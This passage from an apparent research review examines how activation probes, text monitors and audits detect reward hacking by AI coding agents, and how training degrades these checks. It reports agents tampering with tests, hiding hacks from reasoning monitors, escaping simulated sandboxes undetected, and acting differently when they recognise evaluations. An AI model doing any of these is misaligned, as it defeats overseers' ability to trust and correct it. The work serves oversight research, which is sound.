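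In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had up to three rounds to write code for a contest problem, run the visible tests and revise its work. The table compares classifiers that used simple features of the final files with a probe that used activations recorded while the model wrote them. The figures are AUROCs calculated within each problem and then averaged over problems, so a classifier can't score higher by recognising problems where cheating is more likely.

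| Evidence | All problems | Agent can edit the tests | Tests are read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of code structure | 0.816 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 22 features, including copied test values | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and the 22 features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

When the agent could edit the tests, 98% of its cheats involved changing them, and the file features detected cheating slightly better than the probe. When the tests were read-only, the agent could cheat only in the solution itself, and the probe did better. Combining the probe with the file features worked best in both settings.

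The experiment can't show that the probe finds hacks GPT-5.4 would miss, because GPT-5.4 labelled which attempts were cheats by reading the final files and test results. The probe may still be faster. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) has the same problem. It scored an activation monitor for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o's judgement of the answers, so any hack that the monitor flagged and GPT-4o missed counted as an error.

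Pass rates alone would have missed some of the cheats in Jiang and colleagues' data. In 150 attempts with read-only tests, the agent took a shortcut but its program still passed the hidden tests. Other shortcuts failed even the visible tests, so they looked like ordinary failures. To catch these failed hacks, a probe must be fitted with them as positive examples. When the agent could edit the tests, probes fitted only on successful hacks had an AUROC of 0.30 to 0.65 for hacking attempts in general, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for probes fitted on all attempts.

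### A direction for taking shortcuts

A simple check on the code works only if somebody already knows what to look for. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built probes without examples of hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding and computed difference-of-means directions for three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of an evaluation. In one shortcut pair, one sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything, to raise a score, and the other describes fixing the underlying problem.

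They then trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems where the models could overwrite the test function. The shortcut score rose along with the hacking rate and separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The deception score rose slightly, but its values for hacks and other answers overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in one model and hardly at all in the other.

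A deception probe may be the wrong tool for some hacks, as the sorting example from Beigi and colleagues suggested. Wu and Tang go further, suggesting that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. The AUROC is weaker evidence for this, because the direction could be responding to the surface appearance of a test function that checks nothing.

The three directions barely rotated in training, with cosines of at least 0.99 between the old and new versions. However, Wu and Tang computed both versions from the general sentences, so the result doesn't show that a given hack would keep the same score.

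Searching the code for a new test function would have caught these hacks too. A fairer comparison is with a language model judge given only a general description of hacking, not the specific loophole. Wu and Tang tested both the judge and the shortcut score as penalties in training. With no intervention, the 4-billion-parameter model hacked 99.9% of the test problems. This fell to 31.6% with the judge's penalty and to 24.9% with the better of two penalties based on the shortcut score. In the smaller model, hacking fell from 78.9% to 23.6% and 15.1% respectively. The shortcut score's advantage is modest, and Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction after seeing that it tracked hacking best.

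### Fair comparisons with text monitors

A probe can beat a language model judge simply because researchers fitted the probe on labelled examples and gave the judge few or none. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared methods on nine tasks, such as predicting whether a 32-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning. Probes often beat GPT-5.2 on data unlike their training examples, but so did a simple classifier based on word frequencies. A text classifier fitted on the same labels is therefore a better baseline than an untrained judge.

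In Jiang and colleagues' results, an untrained judge (a prompted 8-billion-parameter model) had an AUROC of 0.785, a word-frequency classifier reached 0.953, and the probe reached 0.987. The classifier closed about five sixths of the gap between the judge and the probe using only labelled text.

Probes and output checks can also differ in what information they have access to. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents, some of which had been instructed to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. On the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, with false alarms limited to 1% of steps, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the harmful task began than a strong text monitor did. But the text monitor couldn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning. The activations may have reflected the instruction to do the hidden task, and a policy that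 learned a hack through reinforcement learning would have no such instruction.

Probes can also be applied to the monitor instead of the agent. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) used models of 7 to 27 billion parameters as monitors, which read transcripts of stronger agents and answered whether the agent had reward hacked. A probe on the monitor's activations at the point where it answered caught hacks that the answer missed. Judges that read the monitor's written reasoning did nearly as well as the probe overall and better on one dataset.

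The transcripts contained evidence of these hacks, so here a probe helps a reader make better use of available information. As with a frozen copy, the agent's training can affect these activations only through the text the agent writes.

### After training has defeated a text monitor

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) describes open models trained on two coding tasks with a reward that depended partly on a monitor of their written reasoning. The models learned to keep hacking while their reasoning looked harmless to the monitor. Linear probes on the models' activations during that reasoning still caught most of the hacks.

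This is good evidence that a probe can work after a monitor of written reasoning has failed. But the reward included the monitor and not the probes, so the result doesn't show that probes are generally harder to evade than monitors that read text. A fairer comparison would be with a check on the final code that was also left out of training.

Jiang and colleagues penalised the 8-billion-parameter policy with the word-frequency classifier. Within 240 steps, the classifier's AUROC on the policy's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions, and a probe not used in the training flagged 96% of these cheats. The training defeated this weak text classifier, but not every check on the output. When they used the 22 file features as the penalty in another run, cheating stayed at 1.2% and the classifier's AUROC at 0.98.

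Some tests of behaviour also catch hacks that written reasoning doesn't reveal. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang et al. (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measure the reward it can still get. A model that uses a shortcut can get a high reward after only a small part of its reasoning. Wang et al. report detection gains of over 65% in maths and over 30% in coding compared with large language models that read the reasoning. This method doesn't use activations, but the developer must be able to compute the reward for many shortened attempts.

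### When training puts pressure on the probe

A probe can lose its advantage over a text monitor when it is also used to penalize the model during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares the two as penalties, with ten training runs each of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on coding problems. The model learned to hack in most runs under either penalty.

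The policy first found hacks that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. After hacking became common, the policy's own activations also changed, which lowered the probe's score by 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. No gradients passed through the probe. Fel and colleagues found much less damage without gradients, but their agents had almost stopped cheating. Here the policy kept hacking, so training could keep rewarding the hacks that scored lowest on the probe.

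Probes fitted on hacks from earlier runs of the same task suppressed hacking much better. In repeats of those runs, the scores did not drift. In runs with a new order of training problems, the average score fell by 0.32, even though the probes still suppressed hacking. A developer who saw only the good behaviour in such a run would not know that the probe had become less reliable.

Jiang and colleagues had more success. With strong penalties based on their probes' readings, the share of cheats among passing solutions fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the probes stayed accurate throughout the 120 to 360 steps of training. They had fitted the probes on tens of thousands of labelled attempts at the same kind of task.

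A developer with that many labels must already have a way to recognise the hacks. The probe's main advantage is then that it takes little time. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, it added about 0.1 seconds to a 107-second training step. For hacks that take a lot of work to recognise, the developer would have to fit the probe on other hacks and hope that it transfers. Jiang and colleagues found that this works unevenly. Probes fitted without examples of test tampering detected it with an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment, one of their probes reached 0.917, but the one that had done best in cross-validation reached only 0.634.

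## Designing a monitor that detects the dissociation

Training can lead a probe to give a good reading for a cheating agent by changing the agent's outputs, the encoding or the internal states that drive its actions. No single check detects all three changes, so a developer needs several. Fel and colleagues' five levels of monitoring are a good starting point for detecting changes in the encoding. Detecting the other two changes requires experiments on the activations and audits of what the agent did.

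### Five levels of monitoring

The lowest level uses the original probe unchanged. Each higher level lets the developer change one more thing: first the direction, then the type of probe, then the layer and finally the model.

| Monitor | What may change | Problem it can reveal | Problems it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | Nothing | The probe in use has become less accurate on known examples | The reason for the loss; new kinds of hack |
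| Refitted linear probe | Direction | Re-encoding along a new direction | Nonlinear codes; information that has left the layer |
| Refitted nonlinear probe | Direction and type of probe | A nonlinear code at the same layer | Information that has left the layer |
| Probe at another layer | Direction, type and layer | Information that survives elsewhere or that a later layer has decoded | Properties the model no longer encodes |
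| Another model that reads the text | Everything | Hacks visible in the text, however the policy encodes them | Hacks the text doesn't reveal; any change inside the policy |

The developer runs these monitors on the same labelled examples and looks for the lowest level that still works. If the original probe fails but a refitted linear one works, as in the file-peeking task, refitting repairs the monitor. If only a nonlinear probe works, the policy may encode the information nonlinearly, as DINOv2 did after the eraser at layer 9. If nothing works at that layer, the developer can try later layers. For each comparison, the developer also needs the same measurement from before training, because a nonlinear probe may have been better from the start.

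Probes can also degrade more at some layers than at others. When Fel and colleagues rewarded their harmlessness models using a frozen copy, the original probes for Llama stayed within 0.03 AUROC of a control run at every layer, but those for Mistral lost more AUROC in the last few layers. A developer who fits probes at several layers before training can see where such losses occur.

A monitor that uses another model to read the text is unaffected by changes in the policy's encoding, but it can't show what the policy's decision depended on. Fel and colleagues note that when a model screens job applications, an outside judge can see that an application mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it.

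A text monitor can also miss visible misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

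That figure leaves out the 64% of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Letting the monitor read the model's written reasoning would help, but less so as models need less of it. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. As models write less of their reasoning, internal readings become more useful but also harder to check against what the model writes.

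The five levels do not cover every change. Fel and colleagues mention earlier warnings that a model might delete a representation and relearn it later, or interfere with the monitoring tools. A probe refitted after the deletion but before the relearning would find nothing, and any probe is useless if the agent can edit the probe's records.

### Re-reading a fixed test set

A developer needs a fixed set of examples to compare checkpoints. In the file-peeking task, Fel and colleagues ran the starting model's episodes through the policy again every ten updates. Because the text stayed the same, any change in a score had to come from a change in the policy's activations.

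At each checkpoint, the developer should record the share of hacks above the old threshold, the share of honest episodes above it, and the AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks hacks above honest episodes. The two shares show whether the threshold still works. If only the threshold has failed, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, moving it is enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the probe needs refitting.

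AUROC can also hide a loss that matters in practice, because it averages over all thresholds while a monitor usually has to work at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose one probe scores 90% of hacks above every honest episode and the other 10% below every honest episode. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it catches 90% of hacks with no false alarms. Now suppose a second probe has the same AUROC, but its scores for hacks and honest episodes form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches only 30% of hacks. The share of hacks caught after resetting the threshold to allow 1% false alarms is therefore worth recording as a fourth number.

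The test set needs many honest episodes. With 500 hacks, a catch rate of 95% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is precise enough to reveal most serious failures. But with 500 honest episodes, a false-alarm rate of 1% means five false alarms, and an increase to ten could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 honest episodes, the standard error of the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percentage points.

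The typical length of the activations belongs in the same log, because a change in length can change which programs the probe flags without changing their ranking. In the worked example with eight programs, the score was 2 times the first number plus the second, minus 5.5, and the average cheat, at (3, 2), scored 2.5. If training halved every activation, that cheat would move to (1.5, 1) and score −1.5, so the probe would no longer flag it. If training doubled every activation, the average honest program would move from (1, 1) to (2, 2), score 0.5 and raise a false alarm.

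Activation length matters even more if the monitor skips tokens with unusually long activations, as the training loss did in the harmlessness experiments. A developer should record the share of tokens skipped and the median length over all tokens. In their longest run with gradients through the probe, Fel and colleagues tracked only tokens below the length limit, which they say makes the reported lengths hard to interpret. Normal lengths also don't guarantee normal behaviour. With the frozen copy's reward, Llama's activation lengths stayed within 3% of their starting values, yet longer training with that reward produced repetitive moralising.

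A fixed test set has one large blind spot, which is that it contains only old hacks. Suppose a probe caught 95% of the policy's hacks before training and catches 30% afterwards. To find out why, the developer could save labelled hacks from both times and run each set through both the original and the trained model. The results might look like this:

| Share of hacks caught | Original model's activations | Trained model's activations |
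|---|---|---|
| Hacks written before training | 95% | 85% |
| Hacks written after training | 40% | 30% |

The fixed test set covers only the top row, so it would show a loss of 10 points when the real loss is 65. The left column shows that the probe would have missed most of the new hacks even if the encoding had not changed. Refitting the probe on the old examples might recover the 10 points but would probably do little about the other 55. To recover those, the developer needs examples of the new hacks, which have to come from an audit.

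The checks should also continue until training ends. Fel and colleagues point out that different changes in the encoding develop at different speeds, so a method that looks safe in a short run may cause its monitor to fail in a longer one.

### Keeping some probes out of training

If developers use one probe in training, they should monitor with another that they keep out of training. They should not use this reserved probe to supply rewards, gradients, labels or filters. They should also not use it to choose between checkpoints, because selection alone can make its readings too optimistic.

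Suppose ten checkpoints cheat equally often, and their average probe scores differ only by random noise. The lowest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the true value on average, making that checkpoint look better than it is. If the developer keeps that checkpoint and then measures it with a reserved probe whose noise is independent, the second reading will be right on average.

The two probes may not be independent, though. If the developer fits both on the same examples, both may respond to the same stock phrases or careful tone, and a policy that learns to produce these will get good readings from both. Using another layer or another random split of the data does not solve this. The developer should fit the reserved probe on examples with different surface features, and ideally with labels obtained in a different way.

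A reserved probe also gradually loses its independence as people act on its readings. If a developer abandons three training runs because of those readings and keeps the fourth, the probe has helped to select the fourth. The developer can limit this by using the probe to choose which episodes to investigate, then basing training decisions on the results. A flag can also stop a harmful action immediately without affecting which model the developer keeps.

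### Testing whether the direction still matters

Good results at all five levels would show only that the information is readable. To find out whether the measured state still affects behaviour, the developer has to repeat a steering or removal test on the trained model and compare the result with the one from before training. Suppose steering along a cheating direction changed behaviour in 40% of episodes before training and 10% afterwards. The model then depends less on that direction, so a low reading along it is weaker evidence of honest work than before.

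The push should be a fixed fraction of the typical activation length, since the same absolute push has less effect on longer activations. The test also needs enough episodes. With 400 per condition and rates near 50%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test can detect a change of 10 points but not one of 3. These tests take much more computation than a probe reading, so they should be run at a few points in training, not at every checkpoint.

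The choice of direction also affects the result, because the direction that best detects a property may not be the best one for changing it. Fel and colleagues found this in Waterbirds with a frozen DINOv2 model. Worst-group accuracy reached about 90% when they penalised reliance on the background along a difference-of-means direction, but only about 80% when they used the direction of a classifier trained on the same balanced images. A weak steering effect may therefore mean that the developer pushed in the wrong direction. Recomputing the difference of means on the trained model and testing that direction too would help rule this out.

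Causal tests can still miss a second route to the same behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues removed three directions linked to hacking, their coding model hacked less but did not stop. The monitor therefore also needs a check that doesn't depend on any direction.

### Auditing episodes that look clean

The most direct check is to examine what the agent did in episodes the probe did not flag. Many developers would instead track the number of flags, which can be badly misleading.

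Suppose an agent completes 100,000 episodes, of which 1,000 are hacks. The probe catches 95% of the hacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the 99,000 honest episodes, which gives 950 + 990 = 1,940 flags. After further training, the agent hacks as often as before, but the probe catches only 30% of the hacks. The total falls by a third, to 300 + 990 = 1,290 flags, which could be mistaken for a drop in hacking.

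A real improvement could produce the same number. If the probe still works and h is the number of hacks, then

0.95h + 0.01(100,000 − h) = 1,290

which gives h ≈ 309. The table compares the three situations, with rounded figures.

| | Before training | After training, probe has failed | After training, agent has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 309 |
| Hacks flagged | 950 | 300 | 293 |
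| False alarms | 990 | 990 | 997 |
| All flags | 1,940 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Share of flags that are hacks | 49% | 23% | 23% |
| Hacks not flagged | 50 | 700 | 15 |
| Chance that an audit of 1,000 unflagged episodes finds a hack | 40% | 99.9% | 14% |

Reviewing a random sample of the 98,710 episodes that the probe did not flag can help show whether the probe has failed or the agent has improved. If the probe has failed, 700 of these episodes are hacks, or about 0.71%. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about seven hacks on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0071)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. If the agent has improved, only about 15 of the unflagged episodes are hacks, and the chance of finding at least one in the sample is 14%. Reviewing the flagged episodes wouldn't help, because 23% of them are hacks in either case.

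Finding a single hack does not prove that the probe has become worse, since the same audit would have found at least one hack 40% of the time before training. Finding three or more would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen about 97% of the time if the probe has failed but only about 1.5% of the time if it still misses as few hacks as before.

The audit can also give a rough estimate of the probe's catch rate. Scaling up from seven hacks in 1,000 unflagged episodes gives an estimate of about 690 in all 98,710, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 280 to 1,420. If a review of the flags has confirmed 300 hacks, the probe is catching about 30% of all hacks, with an interval of about 17% to 52%. This estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a catch rate of 95%.

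How many episodes to audit depends on the rarest problem the developer needs to find. If a share h of the unflagged episodes are hacks, a random sample of n contains none with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

| Hack rate among unflagged episodes | Episodes to audit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.71%, as with the failed probe | about 420 |
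| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.016%, as with the improved agent | about 19,000 |

For small rates, n is close to 3/h. By the same rule, if an audit of 1,000 unflagged episodes finds no hacks, the developer can be 95% confident that the hack rate among the unflagged episodes is below about 0.3%. But the 98,710 unflagged episodes could still contain nearly 300 hacks, so a clean audit of that size would not be enough if a single hack could do serious harm.

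These figures require a random sample. An audit of 1,000 episodes from only ten coding problems could miss a hack that the agent uses on other problems. Auditing only the episodes just below the threshold would work well if the probe still ranked hacks above honest work. Many of the lies that Cundy and Gleave's detector missed scored in that range. But in Fel and colleagues' longest run with gradients through a probe, the original probe usually scored harmful answers as safer than safe ones, so the worst cases would have been far from the threshold. A developer can split the audit between high-scoring and random episodes, and use only the random ones for the estimates.

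### When nobody can label the hacks

An audit can find only the hacks its reviewers can recognise. If they recognise a share s of the hacks they examine, the effective hack rate falls from h to s·h. At a hack rate of 1%, reviewers who recognise half the hacks would need to audit 598 episodes instead of 299. If they can't recognise a certain kind of hack, auditing more episodes won't help them find it.

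Hidden tests provide the missing ground truth for many coding tasks. A research summary or a strategic recommendation may have no equivalent, so the developer may have to pay experts to examine a few episodes in depth or wait to see how the advice turns out. Until then, nobody can tell whether the probe readings match the agent's behaviour.

Refitting a probe depends on labels in the same way. Suppose one kind of hack makes up 30% of all hacks and reviewers always mistake it for honest work. A probe refitted on their labels will learn to classify it as honest too. If the test labels come from the same reviewers, the probe can have a measured AUROC of 1 while missing 30% of the hacks.

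Correct labels can also take a lot of work to collect. In the example of the failed probe, a reviewer would have to audit about 14,000 unflagged episodes to find 100 of the missed hacks, and 100 is still a small number for fitting a new probe. Developers can avoid this work by constructing examples, because they then know which ones are hacks. Fel and colleagues computed one of their directions for the file-peeking task from synthetic examples of honest and hacked solutions to general software problems. However, constructed hacks may not resemble the ones a policy discovers, and Jiang and colleagues found that probes transfer unevenly between kinds of hack.

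### Flexible probes that learn the task themselves

Another problem with refitting with a more flexible probe is that it could detect a hack even if the model itself had never represented the program as one. A large enough classifier can learn the labelling task from whatever information about the input is left in the activations. For example, the activations for a short program may contain enough information about its code for a nonlinear probe to detect that the program ignores one of its inputs.

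Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure part of this effect. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the label only by memorising it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

To test a hacking probe, a developer could give each coding problem a random label and apply it to every episode on that problem. Suppose a nonlinear probe is 97% accurate on the real labels and 94% on the random ones, while a linear probe is 94% and 58% accurate. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 3 points for the nonlinear probe and 36 for the linear one. The nonlinear probe can learn almost any labelling of these problems, so its 3-point lead over the linear probe on the real labels is poor evidence that the activations represent hacking.

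A good result on a control task rules out simple memorisation, but the probe might still be computing the property rather than reading it from the network. To test this, the developer can fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network with the same design. Probing the network early in training also helps. In Fel and colleagues' toy network, a nonlinear probe could already read the unwanted feature just after the first erasure, so its success after many more erasures was not evidence that the later ones had created the code. Showing that the model uses the information still requires a causal test.

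If the developer only wants to catch hacks, it makes no difference whether the model itself identifies the hack or the probe infers it from other information in the model's activations, as long as the probe succeeds on new episodes. The difference matters a great deal if the developer wants to claim that the model knows it is cheating, or that training removed this knowledge.

### Models that recognise tests

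Audits and staged tests can also fail if the agent behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent hacks in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test episodes as tests and never hacks in those. Its hack rate in tests is then 0.1%, so the developer needs 2,995 test episodes instead of 299 for a 95% chance of seeing a hack, and will never see a hack if the agent recognises every test.

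Frontier models now often consider whether they are being evaluated or monitored. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they had expected.

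In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for internal evidence linking the model's recognition of a test to its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this recognition to a concrete choice. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

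AISI's 96% is the share of episodes in which the model considered whether it was in a test, while Anthropic's 43% includes only episodes with signs that this also affected a choice. Neither figure shows how the model would have behaved if it had not considered this. cheema criticises the system card for giving little information on how far recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might behave better because it expects a test, or worse because it thinks nobody can be harmed.

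To measure how test awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini after they were trained against scheming. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the written reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they added such signs. In that experiment, a test the model recognised could therefore have missed nearly half of the covert behaviour. The effect may be smaller in other models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports only modest effects on behaviour so far, although the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use.

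Editing a model's written reasoning can't remove a suspicion that the model never writes down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a model to describe activations in English and used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the descriptions by other methods, which is necessary because they can reflect the describing model's own knowledge instead of what the audited model represents.

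A developer can then try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and repeat the audit. If hacking increases, the first audit underestimated it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests that inhibit these representations. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internals to run such tests.

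If hacking does not increase, the result is harder to interpret, because suppressing one direction may leave the model's recognition of the test intact. The probe that found the direction can fail in all the ways a cheating probe can. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the suppression worked, such as a drop in how often the model mentions a test or says it is in one when asked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

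More realistic tests would reduce the problem at its source, and AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for this purpose. Sampling from real use goes further, since the agent can't tell from an ordinary task whether someone will audit it later. This is another reason to audit random unflagged episodes from deployment as well as staged tests, but such an audit finds a hack only after it has happened.

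In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through the software they relied on. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.
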